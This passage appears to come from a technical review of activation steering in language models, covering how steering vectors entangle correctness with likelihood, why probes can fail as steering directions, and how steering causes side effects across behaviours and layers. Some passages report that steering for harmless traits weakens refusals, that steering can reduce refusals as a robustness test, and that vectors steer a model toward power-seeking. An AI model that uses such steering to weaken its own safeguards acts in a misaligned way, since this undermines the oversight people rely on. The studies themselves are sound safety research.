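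### A vector for correct answers that favours wrong ones

An ordinary difference-of-means vector can also have opposite effects on different questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the model's existing preferences. The paper groups all the texts a model might write in reply to a question by the answer they reach. Each group is an answer basin, and its mass is the total probability of its texts. A question is aligned if the correct answer has more mass than the wrong one, and in conflict if it has less.

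Researchers computed two steering vectors for the pretrained 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, one from BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, and one from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. Each vector was the average hidden state at the end of correct answers minus the average at the end of wrong ones. They then added each vector while the model scored candidate answers to new questions from the same dataset. BBQ supplied 100 aligned and 100 conflicting questions, and SafetyBench supplied 300 of each. In both datasets, adding the same vector raised the log-probability of the correct answer more than that of the wrong one on aligned questions, but raised the wrong answer's more on conflicting questions.

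The push strengthened whatever the model already preferred. Suppose it multiplies the log-odds between two answers by 1.5. A correct answer that starts at 70% rises to 78%, but one that starts at 30% falls to 22%. If four out of five test questions are of the first kind, the average probability of a correct answer rises by about 5 percentage points. An engineer who looks only at that average will conclude that the vector promotes correctness.

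How Yu and colleagues built the vector explains much of this. All the source questions were aligned, meaning the correct answers were also the likelier ones, so subtracting wrong from correct mixed the two properties, as with politeness and formality in the earlier example. Yu and colleagues also built vectors from conflicting questions, where the correct answers were the less likely ones. They again subtracted wrong from correct, and these vectors pointed almost the opposite way in a two-dimensional projection. If one vector is correctness plus likelihood and the other is correctness minus likelihood, they can be near opposites only when the likelihood part is much larger. But the projection keeps only the two directions along which the data vary most, so it could hide a smaller part that both vectors share. Averaging the two vectors would cancel the likelihood part and show whether anything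 is left.

Probes trained to recognise correct answers had the same weakness. In all twelve combinations of three multiple-choice datasets and four models, probes trained on aligned questions beat a baseline that picks the answer text with the highest average log-probability, and probes trained on conflicting questions did worse than that baseline. Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, teaching them to prefer the likelier of the two. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test with four options per question, such a probe picked the correct answer 78% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 50% for the baseline.

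Models may still represent correctness separately from likelihood. In a further test, a model wrote 128 solutions to each of a set of mathematical word problems, and the probes chose among them. The probe trained on aligned problems chose a correct solution for 78.7% of the problems, and the one trained on conflicting problems did so for 70.7%. A probe that had learned only to prefer unlikely answers should have done much worse. The steering result also comes from just one fairly small model and two sets of questions with fixed answers.

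### Properties that probes can read but steering does not change

Yu and colleagues' vector did change the model's answers. In two other studies, a probe detected a property well, but steering along its direction had almost no useful effect.

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) tested eight models on technical drawings written out as text, in which two elements may be, for example, parallel, tangent or concentric. They used linear probes on the models' hidden states to identify which of eight labels described the relation between two elements. The probes scored 0.68 to 0.72 on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false ones and weights every label equally. Guessing would score 0.125. When asked for the relation, the models themselves scored only 0.03 to 0.34, and Mistral-7B gave the same label 99.8% of the time.

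They then tried to steer three of the models from "no constraint" to "parallel" by pushing along the difference between the average states of the two classes. At the highest strength, this changed the answer to the target for 0 to 7% of examples, while random directions did so for 0.5 to 8.2%. For a second property, whether the whole drawing has the right number of constraints, steering never produced the target answer. Training the same three models with LoRA on 400 examples raised their scores on the first task from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70.

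The set-up may explain some of this failure. Liang and colleagues tested only two layers in each model and steered with a unit-length direction multiplied by at most 8, which is a small change in a model whose hidden states have large norms. The models also hardly used the relation in their answers without steering, so there may have been no link between the relation and the answer for steering to act on.

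Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, ran a far more thorough search in a much smaller model. They trained a 3-million-parameter network to play a game of combining six given numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each step and can return to an earlier position when it reaches a dead end. Probes on its hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end of the text they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time.

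The group made vectors from probes, from differences of means and by gradient descent on the correct final answer. They added them to attention heads, feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, at several points in the text and at several strengths. No setting gave a consistent improvement. In the comparison of attention heads, which used 256 problems per setting, the best setting corrected five answers and spoiled three, while a probe vector added to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering at every step changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Tests of this size could have missed an improvement of about one percentage point, but not a large one.

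The vectors changed how much the model wrote, how often it backtracked and whether its final expression was well formed.

### Why a good probe can make a poor steering vector

A probe's job is to tell two groups apart, so it makes use of anything that sharpens the distinction, including information about something else. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state holds politeness plus a disturbance from sentence length, and the second holds sentence length alone:

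$$h = (t + n,\; n).$$

The probe $(1, -1)$ reads politeness $t$ perfectly because it subtracts the disturbance $n$. But steering with the probe's direction changes both politeness and length. Adding it gives $(t + n + 1,\; n - 1)$, which later layers will read as politeness up by 2 and length down by 1. To raise politeness by 1 and leave length alone, an engineer would have to add $(1, 0)$ instead.

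The difference of means gives the right answer in this example, as long as the polite and blunt texts have the same average length. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a general theorem that the best single vector for moving negative examples towards positive ones is the mean of the differences between them. If "best" means the smallest average squared distance between the steered negative state and its positive partner, this follows because the mean minimises squared deviations. The theorem fits the result of Li and colleagues, who got more truthful answers from a difference of means than from a probe's direction. However, it covers only where the hidden states land, not what the rest of the network does with them, so vectors trained on the output can still do better.

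Geometry explains only part of the gap. A probe may also read information that the model never uses, or uses only from another place. Liang and colleagues corrupted one element of a drawing and then restored its complete hidden state at an early layer, and the probe's original prediction returned in 75 to 84% of cases. Restoring a state brings back everything the model had computed for that drawing, while a steering vector adds the same direction for every drawing. The researchers suggest that the relation may depend on several features that vary with context. But they judged the restored states by the probe's predictions and the steered ones by the model's answers, so the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing.

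Correctness is also harder to steer than politeness. In the numbers game, a hidden state can encode that the current position is a dead end without containing any hint of a better move. Pushing that state towards "on the right track" then changes the model's assessment of its position without helping it find a better move. A model that represents its text as more polite, by contrast, already has what it needs to choose more polite words.

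### Which behaviours and prompts respond

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* provides the early evidence that the effect of steering depends heavily on the behaviour and the input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues to many more behaviours, and to prompts unlike those used to make the vectors. Steering worked well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others. The effect also varied widely between inputs for the same behaviour, and some vectors lost their effect when the prompt changed.

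Braun tried to explain, from the data used to build each vector, why steering works for some behaviours and not others. He tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, chosen because Tan and colleagues had found that steering worked on only some of them. His first predictor, the agreement between training pairs, is the cosine of the angle between each pair's difference and the final vector. In the toy example of polite and blunt texts, all three pairs differ by exactly (4, 1), so the agreement is perfect.

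His other predictor is how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. He projects every training state onto the line of the vector and computes the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the means of the projections in the two groups, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ their standard deviations. For the polite and blunt texts $d'$ is about 4.5. If the projections follow bell curves, a cut halfway between the means would then misclassify about 1% of texts. At $d' = 1$ it would misclassify 31%, and many of the states that lack the trait would already lie further along the vector than states that have it. A fixed push has no consistent meaning in such a case. Across the 36 datasets, better separation went with more reliable steering.

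Braun also made vectors from seven prompt formats for each behaviour. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, which fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's finding that behaviour doesn't determine the vector. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others, which suggests that rewording the prompts won't help. Braun concludes that such behaviours have non-linear representations, which no single vector can approximate well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper from the same project, says more cautiously that steering is unreliable when the behaviour has no coherent direction.

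Poor separation doesn't prove this, because noisy or badly chosen examples would also lower $d'$. Bhattarai and Alhanai added an artificial setting with superposition to investigate what measures of separation, such as their signal-to-noise ratio, detect.

These measures are useful even without an agreed explanation, because an engineer can compute $d'$ from the training states before generating any steered text. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the geometry of the activations in this way to narrow the search over steering settings. It also notes that earlier vectors made from multiple-choice letters transferred poorly to free text, so a high $d'$ on answer letters may overstate how well a vector will steer essays or conversations.

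A measure computed from the training set gives one number for a whole behaviour, so it can't be used to predict which prompts will fail. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict this from the first few tokens of the steered response. It tests vectors computed by difference of means or with a probe, using 50 synthetic texts with the concept and 50 without. The prediction is available only after the model starts writing, but an operator could still stop a response that is going wrong.

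### Telling the causes apart

Some of the variation between inputs comes from how likely the behaviour was before steering, not from the quality of the vector. *Belief Dynamics* explains its S-shaped curves by assuming that steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behaviour. If that amount is 2, a behaviour that starts at 50% rises to 88%, one that starts at 2% rises to 13%, and one that starts at 95% rises to 99%. These gains of 38, 11 and 4 percentage points would be equal if measured in log-odds.

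A curve that only rises cannot explain why some inputs move the wrong way. Yu and colleagues' result suggests that entanglement can, because the vector contained likelihood as well as correctness, and the two conflict whenever the model prefers a wrong answer. This entanglement came at least partly from the choice of source questions, and an engineer could check for it by balancing questions where likelihood and correctness agree with questions where they conflict. Hewitt's two experiments may also involve entanglement if his vectors are mixtures like those in the toy model. If they are not, later layers may be responding non-linearly.

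When steering has no effect, the first explanations to check are a poor vector and a wrong layer. Both remain possible for the technical drawings, because Liang and colleagues tested only one way of making the vector, at two layers and a limited range of strengths. Training a vector at every layer directly on the models' answers would show whether any single direction works. Both explanations are unlikely for the numbers game, because Nwadike and colleagues used trained vectors and searched widely through the network. There, a fixed vector may be unable to work because the right move is different in every position.

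## Measurements of what else changes when one behaviour is steered

To find side effects, researchers have to score behaviours they were not trying to change. Most of the experiments described so far scored only the target behaviour, sometimes along with a test of general knowledge. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored every response on 67 behaviours.

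### Building the matrix

The 67 behaviours cover the ordinary work of a chat assistant, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies, writing unit tests, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. The group steered the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5. For each behaviour, they made a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They added the vector at every token in one layer near the middle of the network.

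The group kept a vector only if it significantly changed the score for its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models. They still scored all 67 behaviours, because a behaviour that engineers can't steer on purpose may change by accident.

A side effect can appear only when a prompt gives the affected behaviour a chance to occur. For example, a model asked to book a flight has no code changes to keep small. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing tasks and borderline requests about safety.

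They then found the widest range of strengths at which each vector left the text coherent, and sampled four responses to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths within that range. This gave 1,920 responses per vector, or roughly 128,000 per model. Another language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, acted as the judge and rated each response on each behaviour, nearly always from 1 to 4. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge puts 30% on a rating of 2 and 70% on 3, the score is 2.7.

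For each prompt $p$, the group fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ against the strength of the vector for behaviour $i$. The average slope over the 96 prompts is one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p}\hat\beta_{ijp}.$$

The total change in score is the slope times the width of the vector's range. If the range runs from −0.06 to 0.06 and the average slope is 5, the behaviour's score rises by 0.6 points from one end to the other. The group counted an entry as a side effect if it differed significantly from zero, after correcting for the thousands of tests.

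For the smaller Gemma model, the group also subtracted each pair's average effect and checked whether the remaining differences between the six prompt sets recurred in the other half of the prompts. They barely recurred, with a correlation of 0.28. The matrix is therefore good evidence of a vector's average effect, but poor evidence of how that effect differs between settings such as coding and customer support.

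### How common and how large the side effects are

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

A change of 0.25 points is equivalent to one response in four moving up by a full rating, so most side effects are modest, but some are larger. In the smaller Gemma model, the vector for explaining policies clearly also raised the score for initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points. The vector for minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. The experiment could not reliably detect changes below about 0.10 to 0.12 points, so some pairs of behaviours that appear unrelated may have weaker links.

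The 0.007-point change from steering along random directions is nearly thirty times smaller than the median side effect in the smaller Gemma model, even though the steering was 7.5 times as strong as usual. But this control covered only six entries of a matrix and one random seed, so it doesn't rule out larger effects from other random directions.

Most of the side effects follow one pattern. Initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation rise together while short answers and punchy wording fall, or the reverse. This axis from terse to elaborate accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Ong and colleagues also estimated how many patterns contribute, using the participation ratio

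$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$. The ratio equals 1 if a single pattern explains everything and 10 if ten patterns contribute equally. After putting all the scored behaviours on a common scale, they got 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries.

Two checks count against the explanation that this axis appeared simply because the judge gave longer answers higher scores. On responses written without steering, the strongest pattern in the judge's scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance. When the group removed the usual relationship between length and score, the main axis still explained 71 to 76% of the variance in the recalculated matrices.

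Steering therefore seems to create the axis, through mixed contrast data, the model's own computation or both. Prompts for thoroughness, initiative or examples all call for more writing, so the vectors built from them may share an unwanted "write more" component. A model that writes more may also have more room for examples and next steps.

About half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside this main axis, so correcting for it would still leave many side effects. In the Gemma models, these include much of the effect on safety-related behaviours, while in Qwen those behaviours depend more on the main axis.

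All of these numbers depend on the judge, which is a language model. A second judge, from the Qwen family, re-rated some of the responses, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. We know much less about whether people would see the same changes. One of the researchers corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 15 behaviours, and compared the results with the judge's scores on 20 responses per behaviour. The correlation reached the group's own standard of 0.70 for only four of the 15 behaviours. Those four did not include initiative or giving examples, although most of the strongest links involve at least one of these two.

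### Side effects that reverse

Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness also increases uncertainty disclosure, which is how much its responses include about doubts and gaps in knowledge, but steering it towards uncertainty disclosure makes its responses less thorough. This may be because exhaustive answers include caveats along with everything else, while answers that focus on doubts cover less of the subject.

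Reversals of this kind are fairly common. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). These reversals don't look like noise, because across 200 random splits of the prompts into halves, both halves gave the same two signs for 95 to 100% of these pairs.

Engineers often look for possible side effects by measuring the cosine of the angle between two steering vectors. But the cosine is the same whichever vector comes first:

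$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \cos(v_j, v_i).$$

Any symmetric measure of similarity gives one number for a pair of behaviours, so a rule that uses only that number must predict the same effect whether the first behaviour is steered and the second measured, or the reverse. If the true effects are +0.4 and −0.2, the best single guess is their average, +0.1, which misses each by 0.3 and has the wrong sign for the second.

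Such a reversal can occur when the direction used to steer a behaviour differs from the direction along which later layers read it. Suppose the steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for uncertainty disclosure, while later layers read thoroughness along (1, −0.5) and uncertainty disclosure along (0.5, 1). Adding the thoroughness vector raises the uncertainty reading by 0.5, while adding the uncertainty vector lowers the thoroughness reading by 0.5. A cosine check would have predicted no side effect, because the cosine between the two steering vectors is zero.

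In the real models, Ong and colleagues tested how well the cosine predicted the entries for behaviours left out of the fit. It explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models, or 22%, 23% and 19% when they chose the best of five variants for each. The variant that worked best on both Gemma models first rescales the space to allow for how much ordinary hidden states vary in each direction. It was no improvement on Qwen, and an engineer would need the finished matrix to know which variant to use.

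Reversals can't be the only reason for such low figures, because in about three quarters or more of the pairs where steering each behaviour affects the other, the two effects have the same sign. Another difficulty is that the cosine for a pair of behaviours can change between layers. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes at once, found that the vectors for two attributes could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

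Steering for harmless traits has also weakened models' refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the model's directions for refusal. Ong and colleagues dispute that such overlap predicts the effect.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

A forecast that treats the steered and the affected behaviour differently can, in principle, predict a reversal. Ong and colleagues built one from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model, less than 2% of the number needed for the matrix. First they trained a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, four or five layers after the steered one, to predict the judge's score from the hidden state. Then they fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the state at this later layer from the state at the steered layer. The forecast is

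$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j\rangle,$$

the dot product of the transported steering vector and the probe. In the two-dimensional example, if $W$ leaves the vectors unchanged, the forecasts are 0.5 one way and −0.5 the other.

The group tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. The ordinary cosine, judged on its own top tenth, was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and its differences from the forecast are small enough to be due to chance. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it covers more behaviours, because it requires only a probe for the affected behaviour, whereas the cosine requires a working steering vector for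 it.

Ranking a vector's side effects from strongest increase to strongest decrease was harder. The average rank correlation between forecast and measurement was 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the model and on which behaviours the group held back. For the cosine it was 0.14 to 0.28. Repeating the measurements should give a correlation of about 0.79 to 0.91, so the forecast misses most of the reproducible order. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes read poorly. Over all 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

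Most of the shortfall comes from the probes. When the group skipped the map and gave the probes the change in hidden state that steering actually caused, the correlations were still only 0.27 to 0.45. When they refitted the probes on measured side effects from other steering vectors, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. So the later hidden states contain much of the missing information, but probes trained on ordinary text miss it. This is probably because they rely on associations that hold in ordinary text but not under steering, like the earlier politeness probe that subtracts sentence length.

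The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which one the engineer steers. The affected behaviour alone explains 34 to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour explains 5 to 15%. Predicting that the five behaviours that usually change most would be strongly affected was correct 42 to 54% of the time, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecast's top five. Identifying those five requires a matrix for the same model, but an engineer who has one could sensibly test them first.

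### Side effects on standard safety tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, rely less on rubric scores. Many of their 18 datasets contain questions with known answers, although other language models judge the open-ended responses. The group steered models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards five goals: fewer refusals (as a test of robustness), fewer errors about a supplied text, fewer invented facts, less explicit demographic bias and less implicit bias. They tried five steering methods for each and measured entanglement as

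$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on one of the $n$ datasets outside the target. Changes of 2, −2 and 10 percentage points give an entanglement of 6. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. It also means that random variation in the scores counts as entanglement, so values of one or two points may reflect no real change.

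Entanglement stayed below 2% on reasoning tests for every steering goal. It was consistently highest for moral and political judgement and for social behaviour, such as sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong the conversation. In these two groups, it was above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 5% in the other two models. The worst single result was a 76% deterioration in a social behaviour. On this evidence, the exams used in the early steering papers were poorly suited to detecting side effects, because reasoning scores hardly move even when social behaviour changes a lot.

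Steering models away from errors about a supplied text also changed their political answers. Gemma 2 2B agreed more often with left-leaning statements and Llama more often with right-leaning ones. Across all hallucination steering, Siu and colleagues report maximum shifts of 25% to the right and 28% to the left, while the conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives 21% and 19%. The opposite directions are more informative than the exact sizes, because if faithfulness to a text were related in meaning to politics, both models should shift the same way.

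Of two methods for reducing invented facts in Llama, one also made errors about supplied texts rarer, while the other made them more common. At least part of this side effect must therefore come from how each method makes or applies its vector. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition is the general cause of entanglement, but their experiments don't test this.

The study's standard procedure may understate the side effects of careless steering because it excluded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when the goal was to change refusals or hallucinations. Steering only on prompts that matched a learned condition usually reduced entanglement again, though not to zero.

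All this work is limited by the size of the models tested. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, with social behaviours always the most sensitive to refusal steering. Ong and colleagues measured more side effects in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one, and the difference wasn't due to a more sensitive test. Entanglement shows no sign of disappearing as models grow within this narrow range, but we can't infer much from either result about models many times larger.

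### Emotions that move together

Theory predicts that side effects should concentrate on concepts related to the target. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tested this on how a model reads rather than what it writes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories one sentence at a time and, after each sentence, had it rate from 0 to 10 how much each of six emotions applied to the story. Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness.

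The group then mapped the emotions using the ratings the model gave without steering. Emotions with similar patterns of ratings lie close together, and the distances closely match those that psychologists obtained when people rated emotion words for pleasantness and intensity. Distance on the map also predicted the side effects of steering, with a correlation of 0.65, so it accounts for about 42% of the variation in those effects between emotions. For six story genres, such as adventure, the correlation was 0.42, so distance accounts for about 18% of the variation.

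This seems to predict better than the cosine did, but the tests differ in difficulty. The six emotions are closely related, whereas the 67 assistant behaviours range from empathy to unit tests. Ong and colleagues tried something similar on the smaller Gemma model, measuring how similar the judge's ratings of two behaviours were on unsteered text, but this didn't predict the side effects of steering. A map may work within a group of related concepts but fail between groups. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't predict a reversal like the one between thoroughness and uncertainty.

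Bigelow and colleagues found that difference-of-means vectors had smaller side effects than vectors taken from probes, but their largest effect on the target behaviour was also smaller. A fair comparison would measure side effects when both methods change the target behaviour by the same amount.

### Personality vectors at right angles

If overlapping vectors caused most side effects, removing the overlap should remove most of them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology. They made a steering vector for each trait, then adjusted all five together until they were at right angles to each other. GPT-4o-mini rated the steered models' answers to questionnaire items from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering towards a trait and steering away from it for Llama 3 8B.

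| Steered trait | Change in target, original vectors | Largest other change | Change in target, right-angled vectors | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 | 3.2 | −3.1 |

With the original vectors, the largest side effect equalled the intended change on average. After the vectors were adjusted to be at right angles to each other, it was still about nine tenths of the intended change. For example, steering towards openness still lowered neuroticism by 3 points. The second model, Ministral 8B, also showed large side effects after the adjustment, though its neuroticism vector hardly changed neuroticism.

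The two-dimensional example above, in which steering vectors at right angles still interfered, shows why this can happen. The adjustment was also fairly mild, since the new vectors kept 83 to 94% of the original signal. Fluency scores were lower than those the group had reported for the original vectors in earlier work, which suggests that the adjustment, besides helping little, made the text less fluent.

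There are three reasons for some caution about the sizes in the table. The largest possible difference on this scale is 4, so a change of 3 means steering moved the model almost from one end to the other, and steering that strong could easily disturb several traits. The judge may also score a warm, cheerful answer higher on openness, agreeableness and emotional stability at once. Finally, the published figures are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth of a point, so each is probably an average of only eight to ten answers.

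*PERSONA* (2026) reports a much smaller side effect in a different set of personality vectors, which were already nearly at right angles to one another. Steering towards nervousness also raised carelessness, a correlated trait, but only by 18% as much. Although this is only one pair of traits, it shows that a side effect can be small even when two traits are correlated. The near-equal side effects in the Big Five experiment may therefore be partly due to its traits, its strong steering or its judge.

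## Experiments that trace the push through later layers

Two steering vectors at right angles can still interfere, because every later layer processes the changes they make. Researchers trace these changes by running a model on the same text with and without the push and comparing the hidden states, attention weights or output probabilities.

In each later layer, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token's state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A vector added to the residual stream can alter the queries, keys and values, and so change both which tokens the head draws on and what it takes from them. Before the altered state reaches the feed-forward blocks, rescaling shrinks its original content. The blocks then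 respond non-linearly to the rescaled state.

### How a push grows, fades and spreads

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) followed concept vectors through Llama 3.1 8B. They added a vector at layer 2 to the tokens of one of five sentences. In the next layer, all 32 attention heads raised their attention most for the altered sentence. In layers 20 to 31, heads did so only 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The part of the change along the injected direction also decayed roughly exponentially, but by then attention had carried the effects to other tokens. In a version with ten sentences, the model could identify the altered one up to 88% of the time.

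The injections also had a side effect unrelated to the concepts. At the first layer and the highest strength, they multiplied the odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" by about 24 when the question was whether the model had detected an injected thought, and by about 25 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections at layer 8 or later shifted answers to both kinds of question slightly towards "no", although the group had computed new vectors for each layer.

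Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to Llama 2 7B and measured its size relative to the hidden state. Noise at 1% of the state's length usually grew if it entered in an early layer and shrank if it entered in a middle or late one. Noise at 0.01% grew wherever it entered. The group argues that only larger disturbances engage the non-linear parts of the network, such as softmax and normalisation, which pull the state back towards its usual course. Part of the shrinkage may occur because hidden states get longer with depth, so a constant difference becomes a smaller share of them.

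*Chaos in reason* (2026) measured absolute size instead. The disturbances grew in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. The level they reached was almost exactly proportional to their initial size, which doesn't fit well with Jing and colleagues' finding that size changes the pattern. Rounding error in 16-bit numbers also affected very small disturbances. If Jing and colleagues used the same precision, rounding could explain some of the growth they saw at 0.01%, though they argue that the smooth transition between the two patterns rules this out.

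Steering vectors are usually much larger than this noise and point in chosen directions, so these measurements don't show how much of a given steering vector will survive, but they do suggest why its effect may vary between inputs. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved hidden states to unusual positions in the middle layers and found that later layers drew them back towards the usual path. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions of hidden space within which small changes barely affect the output, while crossing a boundary changes it sharply. The same push could leave one input inside its region and carry another across a boundary.

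### Redirected attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied a form of steering that acts only on attention queries, which makes its first effects easy to calculate. The method comes from *DISCO* (2025). It adds a difference-of-means vector $r$ to the query $q_i$ of each steered token, which changes the score for token $j$ by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\alpha\,(r \cdot k_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

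where $k_j$ is that token's key and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores, so attention moves between tokens $j$ and $m$ only if their scores change by different amounts:

$$\delta_j - \delta_m = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}\; r \cdot (k_j - k_m).$$

Suppose an attention head gives a score of 6 to the token for a price and 0 to each of 100 other tokens. The price token receives 80% of the attention. If steering lowers its score by 2 relative to the others, its share falls to 35%.

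Attention in real text is concentrated in a similar way. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, and stronger steering moved more of it. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking and gave it mathematical word problems, it often wrote that a number was missing. In one case it wrote that the problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the prompt stated it.

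They couldn't solve this by preventing all changes in attention, because query steering works through those changes. Removing from the steering vector the directions that account for just 20% of the variation among keys already eliminated most of the steering effect. Their remedy, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), blocks only the movement from focus to tail. They run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and collect the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens. They then find the few directions that contain 90% of the squared length of these differences. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, at right angles and with length one, the corrected vector is

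$$r' = r - UU^{\top}r.$$

They use it only in the 20% of heads where the original vector would disturb the focus most. Attention can still shift from one focus token to another, and they think these shifts account for most of the remaining steering effect.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | Query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (rated 1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Corrigibility (rated 1 to 4) | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
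| Truthful and informative answers | 46.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematical word problems | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% |
| Science questions | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% |
| Following instructions | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% |

SKOP keeps nearly all of the steering effect and recovers most of the lost capability. It also helped the model find a fact planted in a 16,000-token text. The model succeeded 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with steering, and 88.2% with steering and SKOP.

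These results are good evidence that redirected attention causes much of the damage in query steering. Within the heads most at risk, the part of the vector that SKOP removes caused most of the capability loss, and the part it keeps produced most of the steering effect. The losses are large partly because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best, regardless of how much capability the model lost. Siu and colleagues found almost no change in reasoning, but they had excluded settings that changed the model's ordinary predictions too much.

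A vector in the residual stream can also act through the values and the feed-forward blocks, and these routes may matter more than the attention weights. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse more or fewer requests. Making the steered model use the unsteered model's attention weights reduced the steering effect by only 8.8% on average. The reduction was 64% when they restored the unsteered values instead, and 45% when they removed the vector's direct contribution to the feed-forward blocks.

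About a tenth of the connections between the models' components were enough to reproduce 85% of the steering effect. In two of the models, Cheng and colleagues also made steering vectors in three ways. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but all three worked through largely the same connections.

The two attention results are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on the target behaviour, while Luo and colleagues were mainly concerned with the damage to everything else. Redirected attention might contribute little to a change in refusals and still make a model worse at mathematics. Testing a steered model with frozen attention weights on mathematical problems would help settle whether it does.

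### Effects that carry over to later tokens

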